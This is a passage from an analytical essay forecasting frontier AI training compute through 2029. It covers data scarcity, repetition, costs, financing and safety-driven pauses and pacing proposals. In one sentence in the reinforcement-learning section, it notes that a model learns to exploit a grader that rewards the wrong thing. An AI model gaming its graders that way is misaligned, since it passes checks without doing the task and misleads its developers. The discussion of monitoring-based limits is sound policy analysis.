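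| 3x | 10 months | 33 months |
| 2.5x | 12 months | 40 months |

If compute growth fell to 2.5x a year, the current growth rate of chip sales, a tenfold gain would thus arrive almost a year and a half later. The delay would be shorter if algorithms kept improving sixfold a year regardless of compute. The combined gain from compute and algorithms would then fall from 29x to 15x a year. On a log scale, that is 80 percent of the old rate, compared with 58 percent in the study's model.

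It is hard to tell from the evidence which is right. When compute and capability both follow straight lines on a log scale, anything else that grew steadily over the same years, such as the number of researchers, would fit the capability trend equally well. Anthropic's small training runs are compatible with the study's model, because computing spent on experiments can also improve algorithms in that model, and Anthropic's total computing grew almost sixfold in 2025.

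The model also excludes a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without more chips. This simplification was reasonable in 2025 but is more doubtful now, because Claude leads a quarter of Anthropic's research work, although the agents doing that work also need chips.

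## Training data for larger runs

A pretraining run of 10^28 FLOP needs hundreds of trillions of tokens. How soon developers run short of text depends on how many tokens they use per parameter and how much models learn from repeated or model-generated text.

### How data needs grow with compute

The 2022 Chinchilla study fitted pretraining loss, the error a model makes in predicting text, with this formula:

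loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is error that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the error from having too small a model and too little data. With fixed compute, a larger model leaves room for fewer tokens, so a developer has to balance the two. Since α and β are about equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters stays roughly constant as compute grows. Compute (C) is proportional to N × D, so both rise with its square root. With r tokens per parameter:

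D = √(r × C / 6)

Fourfold growth in compute therefore requires only twofold growth in data. Epoch AI found that training datasets have grown 2.7x a year. Past compute growth would have required only about 2.2x, its square root, so developers have probably also been raising the ratio of data to parameters. One reason to do so is that a smaller model trained on more text costs less to serve.

Mixture-of-experts models give developers another reason to train on more tokens. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) compared these models at equal compute and found that loss was lower in sparser models, which use a smaller share of their parameters per token. The best sparse models had more parameters in total but fewer active ones. The extra parameters add capacity, while the smaller active part reduces the compute needed per token, so the same compute covers more tokens. *Compute-Optimal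 Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) found the same shift in new training runs, and *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) found that the best number of tokens per active parameter rises with the number of experts at every compute budget.

Nesov takes 40 tokens per parameter as the best ratio for a dense model, one that uses all its parameters for every token. From the results of Abnar and colleagues, Nesov infers that the best ratio is three times as high, or 120, for a model that uses an eighth of its parameters for each token, and six times as high, or 240, for one that uses a thirtieth. The table shows how many trillions of tokens a run would need if all its compute went to pretraining. The dates assume fourfold yearly growth from 5×10^26 FLOP at the end of 2026.

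| Tokens per active parameter | 2×10^27 FLOP (end of 2027) | 8×10^27 FLOP (end of 2028) | 3.2×10^28 FLOP (end of 2029) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (Chinchilla) | 82 | 163 | 327 |
| 60 | 141 | 283 | 566 |
| 120 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
| 240 | 283 | 566 | 1,131 |

The bottom row is probably too high for most developers. Nesov's own revised guess for Anthropic's Opus 4 models is 60. Sparsity also has drawbacks. Abnar and colleagues found that sparser models did worse at reading comprehension than denser ones with the same pretraining loss. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that denser models keep more of their reasoning ability when data is limited, so a developer short of text has a reason not to make its model very sparse.

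### Nesov's 2028 calculation

Nesov expects a pretraining run of 2×10^28 FLOP in 2028, for a model that uses a thirtieth of its parameters for each token. At 240 tokens per active parameter, the best size is √(2×10^28 / (6 × 240)), or about 3.7 trillion active parameters. Training it takes about 900 trillion tokens. Nesov assumes that a developer has 200 trillion unique tokens, perhaps half of them text, so the run needs 4.5 times as many tokens as the developer has.

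The developer can make up for this shortfall with a larger model, repeated passes over the data (epochs), or both. Nesov splits the shortfall equally between the two. The square root of 4.5 is about 2.1, so the model grows 2.1-fold to 7.9 trillion active parameters and sees the 200 trillion tokens 2.1 times. The compute is unchanged, since 6 × 7.9×10^12 × 4.2×10^14 is again 2×10^28. But the larger model takes 2.1 times as much arithmetic per token to serve, so customers would cover part of the data shortage through higher prices.

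### How much text there is

In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated for Epoch AI that the effective stock of public human text is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They started from Google's index of about 250 billion web pages, with some 7,000 bytes of text per page and four bytes per token. Allowing for uncertainty in each number, they got a median of 510 trillion tokens. They judged that developers could use 10 to 40 percent of this without hurting performance much, which leaves roughly 50 to 200 trillion unique tokens. Training on the same text more than once then raises the effective total by a factor of three to five.

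The 300 trillion tokens already include several passes over the same text, so multiplying by a number of epochs would count repetition twice. Nesov's assumption of about 100 trillion unique text tokens is well within the range before repetition is counted.

Villalobos and colleagues gave an 80 percent chance that models would use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032. Their median was 2028, when they expected a run of 5×10^28 FLOP at 20 tokens per parameter. Compute has grown more slowly than they assumed. At 4x a year from 5×10^26 FLOP, a run of that size would come only in spring 2030. With more tokens per parameter, a smaller run would use the whole stock, which brings the date forward. By 2028 the stock would be about 400 trillion tokens, and at 60 tokens per active parameter, a run of 1.6×10^28 FLOP would use all of it. The trend reaches that size in mid-2029. At 240 tokens per active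 parameter, 4×10^27 FLOP would be enough, which the trend reaches in mid-2028. Slower compute growth and higher token ratios roughly cancel, so the original median still looks reasonable.

Epoch's earlier forecast is a reason for caution about predicting when training text will run out. In 2022 it put the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens and expected models to use it up by 2024. It raised the estimate after other researchers showed that carefully filtered web pages could beat books and papers as training data, and that models could learn from repeated text. Better filtering can also make each token more useful. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of datasets and model designs published between 2019 and 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, better data had the same effect as 12 times more compute, and better model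 designs had the same effect as 3.7 times more. However, the experiment was far below frontier scale, and strict filtering leaves fewer tokens.

New writing will add little, because the web grows only about 3 percent a year. Private text is a larger source. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that social media and messaging apps each hold around a thousand trillion tokens, and that using all of it would delay the shortage by about a year and a half. But training on private messages would violate users' privacy, and the text is split among rival companies. Paying people to write is even less practical, because ten million people typing all day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

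### Experiments with repeated data

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters, some on fresh text and others on the same text many times over. In one comparison, a model that saw 44 billion tokens four times ended with a loss only 0.5 percent higher than one that saw 178 billion tokens once. They fitted this formula, in which U is the number of unique tokens and R the number of epochs:

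effective tokens = U × [1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−(R − 1)/15))]

Under this formula, training on 200 trillion tokens 4.5 times is equivalent to training once on about 820 trillion unique tokens, so the 2028 run could make up nearly all of its shortfall just by repeating data.

However, the formula assumes that extra epochs never do harm, and later experiments found that they can. A model that sees the same text too often overfits, which means that it memorizes particular documents at the expense of general patterns. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models with up to a billion parameters and added a penalty for this to the Chinchilla formula. Its simplest form, with a fitted constant P, is:

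penalty = P × (R − 1) × N / U

The penalty for repeating data grows with model size, so a larger model should make fewer passes over the same data. In one test with 500 million unique tokens, the Chinchilla formula gave 700 million parameters and 10 epochs. The full version of the new formula gave 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs, and that model predicted text better, with a perplexity of 17.7 against 20.4 (lower is better). This matches Nesov's equal split, which would cover the tenfold shortfall with about 3.2 times the parameters and 3.2 epochs, since 3.2 is roughly the square root of 10. In two other tests, though, the new formula covered less of the shortfall with model size and gave five epochs.

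*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) makes a stronger case for repetition. It compared models of 23 million to 361 million parameters, trained for up to 16 epochs, with models trained on fresh data. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh ones. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones, on average, after about 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24 epochs, where D is the number of training tokens, including repeats, and N is the number of parameters. For Nesov's enlarged 2028 model, that would be seven epochs, well above the planned 2.1.

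Chai and Xiong also found that the best ratio of tokens to parameters falls only slightly when data is scarce, so repetition should cover most of the shortfall. If the ratio in the 2028 run fell by a fifth, from 240 to 192, the model would have 4.2 trillion active parameters and be trained on four passes over the data. It would cost about half as much to serve as Nesov's version, so heavier repetition looks like the better choice. Bryant (2026) likewise found in *Practical Scaling Laws* that the best plan shifts toward smaller datasets and more passes as data gets more expensive.

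All of these models were tiny by frontier standards, which may make repetition look worse than it is. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) proved, for a much simpler kind of model, that the useful number of epochs rises with the size of the dataset. Sparsity, however, could make repetition more harmful than these experiments suggest. The penalty depends on the number of parameters, and the experiments used dense models, so it's unclear whether inactive parameters count. In Chai and Xiong's fit, counting them would make the penalty nearly 40 times larger for a model that uses a thirtieth of its parameters for each token. This is the main reason to doubt that very sparse models can safely make four passes over their data.

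Developers can also use extra compute to get more out of scarce data. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) limited training data to 200 million tokens but set no limit on compute. They used much stronger regularization, which discourages memorization, and averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimated that with unlimited compute, the standard method would need 5.17 times as much data to match the result. They also trained a single small model to imitate eight averaged ones, which kept 83 percent of the gain from averaging. A fivefold saving in data would cover the shortfall in Nesov's example, but that run has a million times as much data as the experiment. If the method works at that scale, scarce data would give developers a reason to buy more compute.

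### Code, images, video and synthetic text

Some other kinds of data can replace ordinary text. Muennighoff and colleagues found that adding Python code could double the effective number of tokens, even for tasks in ordinary language. Images and video could add much more. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the internet held about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. If each image or second of video counts as 22 text tokens, as Epoch estimated, together they would add about 400 trillion tokens. Audio might add another 50 to 100 trillion.

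The model Chameleon-34B used 1,024 tokens per image, but using more tokens per image raises the token count of the image stock without adding information. It is unclear how much a model learns about writing or reasoning from training on video. Developers will train on images anyway, because customers want models that can read a chart or operate a computer, but there is little evidence that visual data can replace most of the missing text.

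Models can generate more text than any developer could use. OpenAI's models were producing about 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. The difficulty is quality, because a model trained repeatedly on model output can lose the variety of human writing, though mixing in human text reduces the problem. Synthetic data works best where checking an answer is easier than producing it, as in mathematics and programming, because a developer can generate many answers and keep only the correct ones. According to *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*, this method is already standard in later training stages and has started to spread into pretraining.

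Generating good synthetic data takes a lot of compute. Epoch AI considered a developer that uses an existing model to write training data for a new one with 10 times the training compute. The existing model has to produce text better than its usual output, which it can do by reasoning step by step, using about 10 times the normal compute. Generating the dataset then takes about as much compute as training on it, which doubles the total. Because the European Commission counts the compute used to generate synthetic data toward a model's training total, a shortage of human text could raise reported training compute while reducing the performance gained per FLOP.

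### Why reinforcement learning needs tasks and graders

In reinforcement learning, the model writes most of its own training text, and the developer supplies tasks and graders to score its attempts. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 model generated trillions of tokens during its reasoning training from tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems and solutions.

A software bug makes a good training task because the project's tests can show whether a fix works. The AI developer can also have a model write new tests, which is usually easier than fixing the bug. A legal argument or a business plan is harder to grade, and a model will learn to exploit a grader that rewards the wrong thing. If every attempt at a task succeeds or every attempt fails, the scores don't show which attempts were better, so developers need harder tasks as their models improve.

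The number of tasks could become a limit. Generating a token and then training on it takes about eight FLOP per active parameter. With 450 billion active parameters, 10^28 FLOP would cover about 2,800 trillion tokens. If each attempt took 100,000 tokens and the model attempted each task 1,000 times, the developer would need 28 million tasks. The tokens per attempt and attempts per task are guesses, but a very large run would probably need far more tasks than experts could write one by one.

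Companies already pay for ready-made training data. Snorkel AI, which sells it, tripled its valuation in a year to more than $3.5 billion, according to *大模型竞争进入下半场* (姚, 2026). In one of its medical projects, experts wrote eight rules for classifying patient records and tested them on 3,200 records they had labeled by hand. Rules like these let a few experts produce a lot of data, but someone has to write and test them for each new field.

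### What a shortage would cost

The Chinchilla formula gives a rough estimate of how much a data shortage would hurt Nesov's 2028 run. The next table assumes that both exponents are 0.34 and that a repeated token is worth 0.9 of a fresh one over about two epochs and 0.8 over four. The last column shows the compute needed to reach the same loss with unlimited data.

| Use of 2×10^28 FLOP | Active parameters | Epochs | Equivalent compute |
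|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited data | 3.7 trillion | 1 | 2.0×10^28 |
| Mostly repetition | 4.2 trillion | 4 | 1.7×10^28 |
| Nesov's equal split | 7.9 trillion | 2.1 | 1.5×10^28 |
| No repetition | 16.7 trillion | 1 | 1.0×10^28 |

For the developer, the data shortage would be like losing about a sixth to a quarter of its compute if repeating data works, and half if it doesn't. When compute grows 4x a year, losing a quarter delays progress by two or three months, and losing half delays it by six.

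If very sparse models can't learn from repeated data, a developer could train one that uses an eighth of its parameters instead of a thirtieth. Nesov estimates that this would halve the benefit of its compute. A single pass over 200 trillion tokens would then leave about a third of the original benefit, a setback of roughly 10 months. The loss would be serious on a project costing billions of dollars, but the run would still produce a better model than a smaller run on the same data.

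Villalobos and colleagues calculated that growing the model while data stays fixed could provide the equivalent of up to 100 times more compute before progress levels off. At fourfold yearly growth, training runs would take more than three years to reach that limit, and repeating data and adding synthetic data would raise it further, so a data shortage is unlikely to halt growth before 2030.

A data shortage is more likely to change how a large run uses its compute. As fresh text gets scarcer, each additional FLOP of pretraining improves the model less, so developers have more reason to use compute for reinforcement learning or generating data. Pretraining compute could then grow more slowly than 4x a year while total training compute kept that pace, provided developers can find enough tasks worth training on.

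## Paying for the computing

A training run costs far less than the cluster it runs on, because the run takes a few months and the chips last for years. Grok 4's run cost an estimated $490 million, less than Anthropic now spends on computing in a week. The clusters for later runs will cost tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, and AI developers will need other companies and lenders to pay for most of that upfront.

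### The cost of one gigawatt

The loans behind Anthropic's new sites put the cost of a gigawatt at about $45 billion. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), investors committed $34.5 billion to buy more than 1 GW of Google's TPU systems. They also lent $15.2 billion to build five data centers with 1.43 GW of IT power, or $10.6 billion per gigawatt. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put the total cost at up to $50 billion per gigawatt, according to The Information.

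The next table shows this as a yearly cost, using the five-year term of the TPU lease and interest rates close to those on the loans. The 15 years for the buildings is a guess.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Computing equipment, $34.5 billion | Repaid over 5 years at 6% | $8.2 billion |
| Buildings, $10.6 billion | Repaid over 15 years at 7.75% | $1.2 billion |
| Electricity | $60 per megawatt-hour, 1.3 GW including cooling, 70% of capacity | $0.5 billion |
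| Total | | $9.9 billion |

A 100-day run on the whole site would therefore cost about $2.7 billion, or 6 percent of the site's price. If the site had as much computing per watt as Stargate Abilene, the run could reach about 4×10^27 FLOP in BF16, eight times the compute used to train Grok 4. It would cost five or six times as much as that training did.

### How the cost of a run grows

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the hardware and energy cost of frontier training runs had grown 2.4x a year since 2016. Epoch AI now puts the growth in training costs at 3.5x a year. Its other trends give a similar figure. Compute has grown 5x a year since 2020, and the performance of AI chips per dollar has improved 1.49x a year since 2023. Dividing the growth in compute by the improvement in chips gives cost growth of 3.4x a year. If compute grew 4x a year instead, costs would grow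 about 2.7x.

The cost of the most expensive known training run has grown more slowly. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg finds that it rose roughly tenfold between GPT-4 and July 2026, or about 2x a year. Growth was probably slower because nobody has disclosed a larger run than Grok 4.

The table below starts from $490 million at the end of 2026. It assumes that a cluster costs 17 times as much as a 100-day run on it, as in the gigawatt example.

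| End of | Run, if costs grow 2.7x a year | Its cluster | Run, if costs grow 3.5x a year | Its cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $1.3 billion | $22 billion | $1.7 billion | $29 billion |
| 2028 | $3.5 billion | $59 billion | $6 billion | $100 billion |
| 2029 | $9.5 billion | $160 billion | $21 billion | $350 billion |

At $45 billion per gigawatt, the 2.3 GW of IT power planned for Fairwater Wisconsin would cost about $100 billion. A cluster for 2029 would cost more than any single site now planned, even at the lower growth rate.

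### What developers spend now

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending is growing about 4x a year, and OpenAI's about 3x. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, Epoch AI reports.

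Either company could easily afford the largest known run. Anthropic's bill for that one quarter would pay for 20 such runs. Even the 2029 run in the table would cost only 25% to 50% of Anthropic's current yearly spending, so the price of a single run is unlikely to stop anyone.

Growth in total spending is harder to sustain. Two more years at these rates would bring Anthropic to about $640 billion a year and OpenAI to $450 billion. Together, they would be spending far more than the five biggest cloud companies are investing this year. That growth will almost certainly slow before 2029, and the largest training run could then stay on trend only by taking a larger share of the budget.

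### Who finances the build-out

Developers rent most of their computing, so other companies usually pay for construction. The biggest investors are Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. According to The Next Web (2026), analysts in July expected about $730 billion of AI capital spending in 2026, up from a January forecast of $485 billion. In the first quarter, investment in AI data centers, hardware and networking reached 1.4 percent of US GDP, which Epoch AI says is double its earlier share.

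Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle used to pay for construction out of operating cash flow, the cash their businesses generate before any investment. Epoch AI found that their capital spending grew 70 percent a year from 2023 to early 2026, while their operating cash flow grew 23 percent. On those trends, their combined spending would exceed their combined cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle's spending already exceeded its cash flow, and Amazon's was about to. Alphabet's would do so in early 2027, Meta's later that year and Microsoft's in 2028. All five companies are still profitable, partly because accounting rules spread the cost of equipment over its useful life.

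The 70 percent growth in spending matters for training because the current growth in chip supply depends on it. When spending grows 1.7x a year and computing per dollar grows 1.49x a year, the amount of computing sold grows 2.5x a year, as it does now. If the five companies increased spending only as fast as their cash flow, supply would grow about 1.8x a year.

Sustaining 70 percent yearly growth in spending will take a lot of outside money. If spending and cash flow are both about $730 billion in 2026, spending would exceed cash flow by $340 billion in 2027 and $1 trillion in 2028. The Bank of England estimates that large technology firms will sell more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, over twice as much as last year. That is about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*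 (2026). The Decoder reports that Alphabet also raised $85 billion by selling shares, and FactSet (2026) finds that the companies are making more use of large leases.

Suppliers also help raise money by backing their own customers. For Anthropic's TPUs, a company set up for the purpose borrows the $34.5 billion, buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which supplies the chips, covers losses on most of the debt, up to a reported $29 billion. Google gives similar support for the rent on the buildings. The lenders accepted 5.75 percent interest on the largest part of the Broadcom-backed debt but wanted 8.5 percent on the $4.5 billion without that backing, which is also repaid last.

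Some suppliers invest directly in their customers. Amazon put $5 billion into Anthropic in April, with an option to add up to $20 billion, and Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026).

### Will the money run short?

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one area has become more likely to spread. For example, if Anthropic defaulted, Broadcom could owe billions of dollars under its guarantee just as it lost one of its main customers.

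Higher interest rates alone would raise costs only modestly. Adding two percentage points to both loans in the gigawatt example raises the site's yearly cost by about 6 percent. The greater danger is that lenders refuse to lend or demand far more security than developers can offer.

OpenAI's finances give funders some reason to hesitate. According to Forlini (2026, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*), its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20 percent below plan. The company expects to burn $45 billion of cash this year and is struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round. On December 4, the day the news spread, Nvidia's shares fell 8 percent and CoreWeave's fell 12 percent, though Nvidia had other troubles that week. Landymore (2026, *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening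 Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*) puts OpenAI's operating loss last quarter at $13.5 billion.

Two months of flat revenue are weak evidence of a lasting problem for OpenAI. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) found that the company's annualized revenue had tripled in the year to August. OpenAI has $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough to last nearly three years at its current burn rate. But it can't triple its compute spending again without more revenue or new investors. If revenue stayed flat, spending another $100 billion in 2027 would use up the $130 billion within the year.

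Anthropic is in a much stronger position. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent, and $131 billion on hand. Its public offering in November raised another $81 billion. Revenue grew 45 percent in the quarter, which Mowshowitz describes as a slowdown, but that rate compounds to 4.4x a year, enough to keep pace with the compute bill.

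Epoch AI argues that financing is unlikely to limit computing growth in the near term, citing Anthropic as evidence. Lenders provided nearly $50 billion for a plan that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion, and they arranged much of the money before that revenue rose sharply. Broadcom and its financial partners describe the TPU deal as the first in a program for more than 20 GW through 2028.

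That argument is convincing for 2027. It is less convincing for 2028, because 20 GW of similar equipment would cost about $690 billion, 20 times the first deal, and the cloud companies would be seeking up to $1 trillion in the same year. Developers' revenue might justify such loans, but the market has never had to supply that much. I expect the cloud companies' borrowing to become the problem before the cost of training does.

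### Which commitments bind

Anthropic's prospectus, filed before it sold shares, shows how much spending the company has already promised. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counts $630 billion in seven contracts, and Anthropic can't cancel 70 percent of that total. Other readers of the filing get totals from $542 billion to about $800 billion, probably because they treat leased chips differently.

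| Commitment | Amount | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's non-cancellable contracts | $441 billion | Anthropic owes it even if it doesn't use the capacity |
| The rest of the seven contracts | $189 billion | Anthropic may be able to cancel |
| Data center leases signed in 2026, all tenants | Almost $1 trillion | Binding, by SemiAnalysis's count |
| Loans for Anthropic's TPUs | $34.5 billion | Committed, but paid out as racks arrive |
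| Amazon's further investment in Anthropic | Up to $20 billion | Optional |
| Broadcom's program for 20 GW | About $690 billion at the same price | A plan |

Anthropic has deals worth $417 billion that start in 2026 or 2027 and last between one and 20 years, and another $125 billion to $150 billion in deals that start between 2028 and 2031, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. The reported figures don't give payments by year, but three of the deals allow a rough estimate. If payments are spread evenly, the SpaceX deal (up to $120.5 billion through 2029) comes to about $35 billion a year, and rent for data centers that Anthropic will equip itself ($125.2 billion over five years) comes to $25 billion. The Amazon deal adds $10 billion, bringing the total to about $70 billion a year before counting Google or Microsoft, compared with a current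 rate of $40 billion.

Anthropic's customers have promised to spend much less than Anthropic has promised to spend on computing. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases as of June, and that many can leave with little or no notice. Anthropic's computing contracts therefore make it likely that the capacity will exist in 2027 and 2028, but not that Anthropic will be able to pay for it.

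### How soon a funding shock would reach training

If lenders pulled back sharply in early 2027, runs ending that year would hardly change, because most sites due in 2027 are under construction and have their financing. Chip purchases would fall next, since chips and the equipment around them make up about three-quarters of a site's cost and buyers order them late. A wafer takes five to seven months to become working capacity, so the number of new chips coming into use would drop around the end of 2027, in time to affect runs in 2028. A gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so the loss of new sites would show up only in 2029.

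Canceling a training run would save a developer very little in the short term, because it would still owe rent on the chips. The effect of a financial shock on the run would depend on whether credit or demand had fallen. If credit became scarce while customers still wanted more than the company could supply, it would probably move chips from research to serving paying users. Anthropic could move many chips this way, since it spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and development in the first half of 2026 and $2.4 billion on serving customers. If demand collapsed, chips would sit idle, and using them for a large run would add little cost beyond electricity.

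The next table shows how different paths for world spending on AI chips would affect a training run of 3.2×10^28 FLOP at the end of 2029, the size it would reach if training compute grew 4x a year. The run needs 9.3 million H100-equivalents for 100 days in BF16. Performance per dollar improves 1.49x a year in every row, and the last column assumes a developer with 15 percent of the world's chips.

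| Spending on AI chips after 2026 | Chips sold by the end of 2029 (millions of H100-equivalents) | Run's share of the developer's chips |
|---|---|---|
| Grows 70% a year | 870 | 7% |
| Grows 23% a year | 430 | 15% |
| Stays flat | 280 | 22% |
| Halves in 2027, then stays flat | 170 | 37% |

Even if spending halved, there would be enough chips for one such run, but few developers would devote more than a third of all their chips to it. If spending stayed flat, fourfold yearly growth might continue at a company willing to cut its other research.

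A developer's bankruptcy would remove a competitor but leave its chips available. In the TPU deal, the racks are the lenders' collateral, and Broadcom can take over Anthropic's lease or arrange a sale. Another company could then train on the same hardware, probably at a lower price.

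## Safety delays, legal limits and export controls

A developer with the money, power and chips for a larger training run may still decide to wait, or a government may make it wait. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. He also asked Congress to slow the whole industry down.

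### Anthropic's postponed run

Anthropic delayed training mainly to protect the new model's weights (the trained parameters, which a thief could copy and run) and to improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend). According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), no security incident prompted the decision, and Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety progress by January.

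Other changes could slow Anthropic further. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company has paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. More than 100 technical staff are moving to safety and security work, including several of the most senior people who had worked on capabilities.

If compute grows by a factor of g a year, a developer delayed by d years has g^(−d) times the compute it would otherwise have had at any given date. The last column applies this to a run of 3.2×10^28 FLOP, the size that 4x yearly growth would reach at the end of 2029.

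| Delay | Compute lost at 3x a year | Compute lost at 4x a year | Run at the end of 2029, 4x trend (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 4% | 5% | 3.0×10^28 |
| Six weeks | 12% | 15% | 2.7×10^28 |
| 90 days | 24% | 29% | 2.3×10^28 |
| Six months | 42% | 50% | 1.6×10^28 |
| One year | 67% | 75% | 8×10^27 |

A six-week delay is therefore much smaller than the uncertainty in the starting point, while a year's delay costs a factor of four.

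The 15 percent is probably too high for Anthropic, because new chips keep arriving while it waits. A company whose computing grows 4x a year adds about 17 percent in six weeks. If it uses the extra chips, the postponed run will be large enough to return to the trend. Nesov guesses that this run will use 1.5×10^27 FLOP. A three-month run of that size starting in January would finish in April 2027. Growth of 4x a year from 5×10^26 FLOP at the end of 2026 would reach only about 7.5×10^26 by then.

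A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asks whether Anthropic has just finished one round of pretraining and is moving on to later training stages, as it would have done anyway. Others reply that moving so many researchers is expensive, and that employees would probably expose a fake pause. The pause is probably real, but it covers only pretraining. Anthropic could use the chips for reinforcement learning in the meantime, which also counts toward training compute.

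### What the pacing proposals would limit

Several people at the leading companies want rules that would slow everyone. Neither the main proposals nor the compute thresholds already in law cap the number of FLOP. The thresholds determine which developers have extra duties.

| Proposal | What it would restrict | Effect on training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | Use of a new model to help build better ones | No cap |
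| Capability thresholds | Training or release of models whose safety hasn't kept up | No cap in FLOP, but could stop a run |
| Common limits on pretraining loss | Pretraining beyond a certain loss | Restricts pretraining indirectly, but not reinforcement learning |
| Wider set of capability measures | Depends on the limits chosen | No cap |
| Smaller share of chips for capability research | Training, experiments and internal use combined | Caps the total, but not any single run |

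The first two are among Amodei's five principles for legislation. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarizes them as rules only for companies at or near the frontier. These companies would have to assess risks every time they start training a frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models and could block both releases and internal training. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with employee-like access, much as bank supervisors do.

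The fourth principle is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human involvement. A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to the pressure on AI companies to keep releasing models.

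The waiting period wouldn't stop a company from training its next model on schedule with the methods it already has. But if a company that normally doubled its compute every six months delayed each new run by the full wait, a 14-day wait would cut its growth from 4x a year to 3.6x, and a 90-day wait would cut it to 2.5x. After three years, its compute would have grown 16x with the 90-day wait, instead of 64x with no wait. This worst case assumes the company doesn't use the extra time to build larger clusters, but it shows why a recurring delay matters more than a single one.

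The fifth principle could have a larger effect because it would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. The length of the delay would depend on how quickly the company solved the safety problem, so nobody can predict whether it would last weeks or years.

### OpenAI's proposed limits on loss

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes pretraining loss as a common measure for all developers. This loss, or log-perplexity, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token, averaged over all tokens. A lower loss means better prediction.

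*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes both parts of the proposal. Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, and wants developers to agree on how to test models at that level before anyone uses them. Pachocki also wants them to commit to limits they won't cross until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to the current method of monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning. Pachocki doesn't say where the first limit should be.

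A limit near that range could apply soon. According to a fit by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. Going from GPT-4o's score of about 0.90 to 0.70 would take about nine years at the old rate and about 15 months at the new one. If OpenAI's models were still near 0.90 when the acceleration began in February 2026, they would reach 0.70 around mid-2027, and internal models could get there earlier. However, the new rate is based on less than a year of models, and OpenAI tests them on a small set of text.

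A fixed limit on loss would allow less training compute each year, because improvements in pretraining have cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year. At that rate, a loss that takes a developer 3×10^27 FLOP to reach today would take 10^27 FLOP in a year and 3.3×10^26 in two years. Under a fixed limit on compute, models would instead get more capable as methods improve. A METR staff member quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, prefers perplexity to compute for this reason.

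A developer could still use more compute than it needed to reach a given loss, for instance by training a smaller model for longer because it would be cheaper to serve. So even pretraining compute might not fall as fast as expected from these numbers.

### Kaplan's objections

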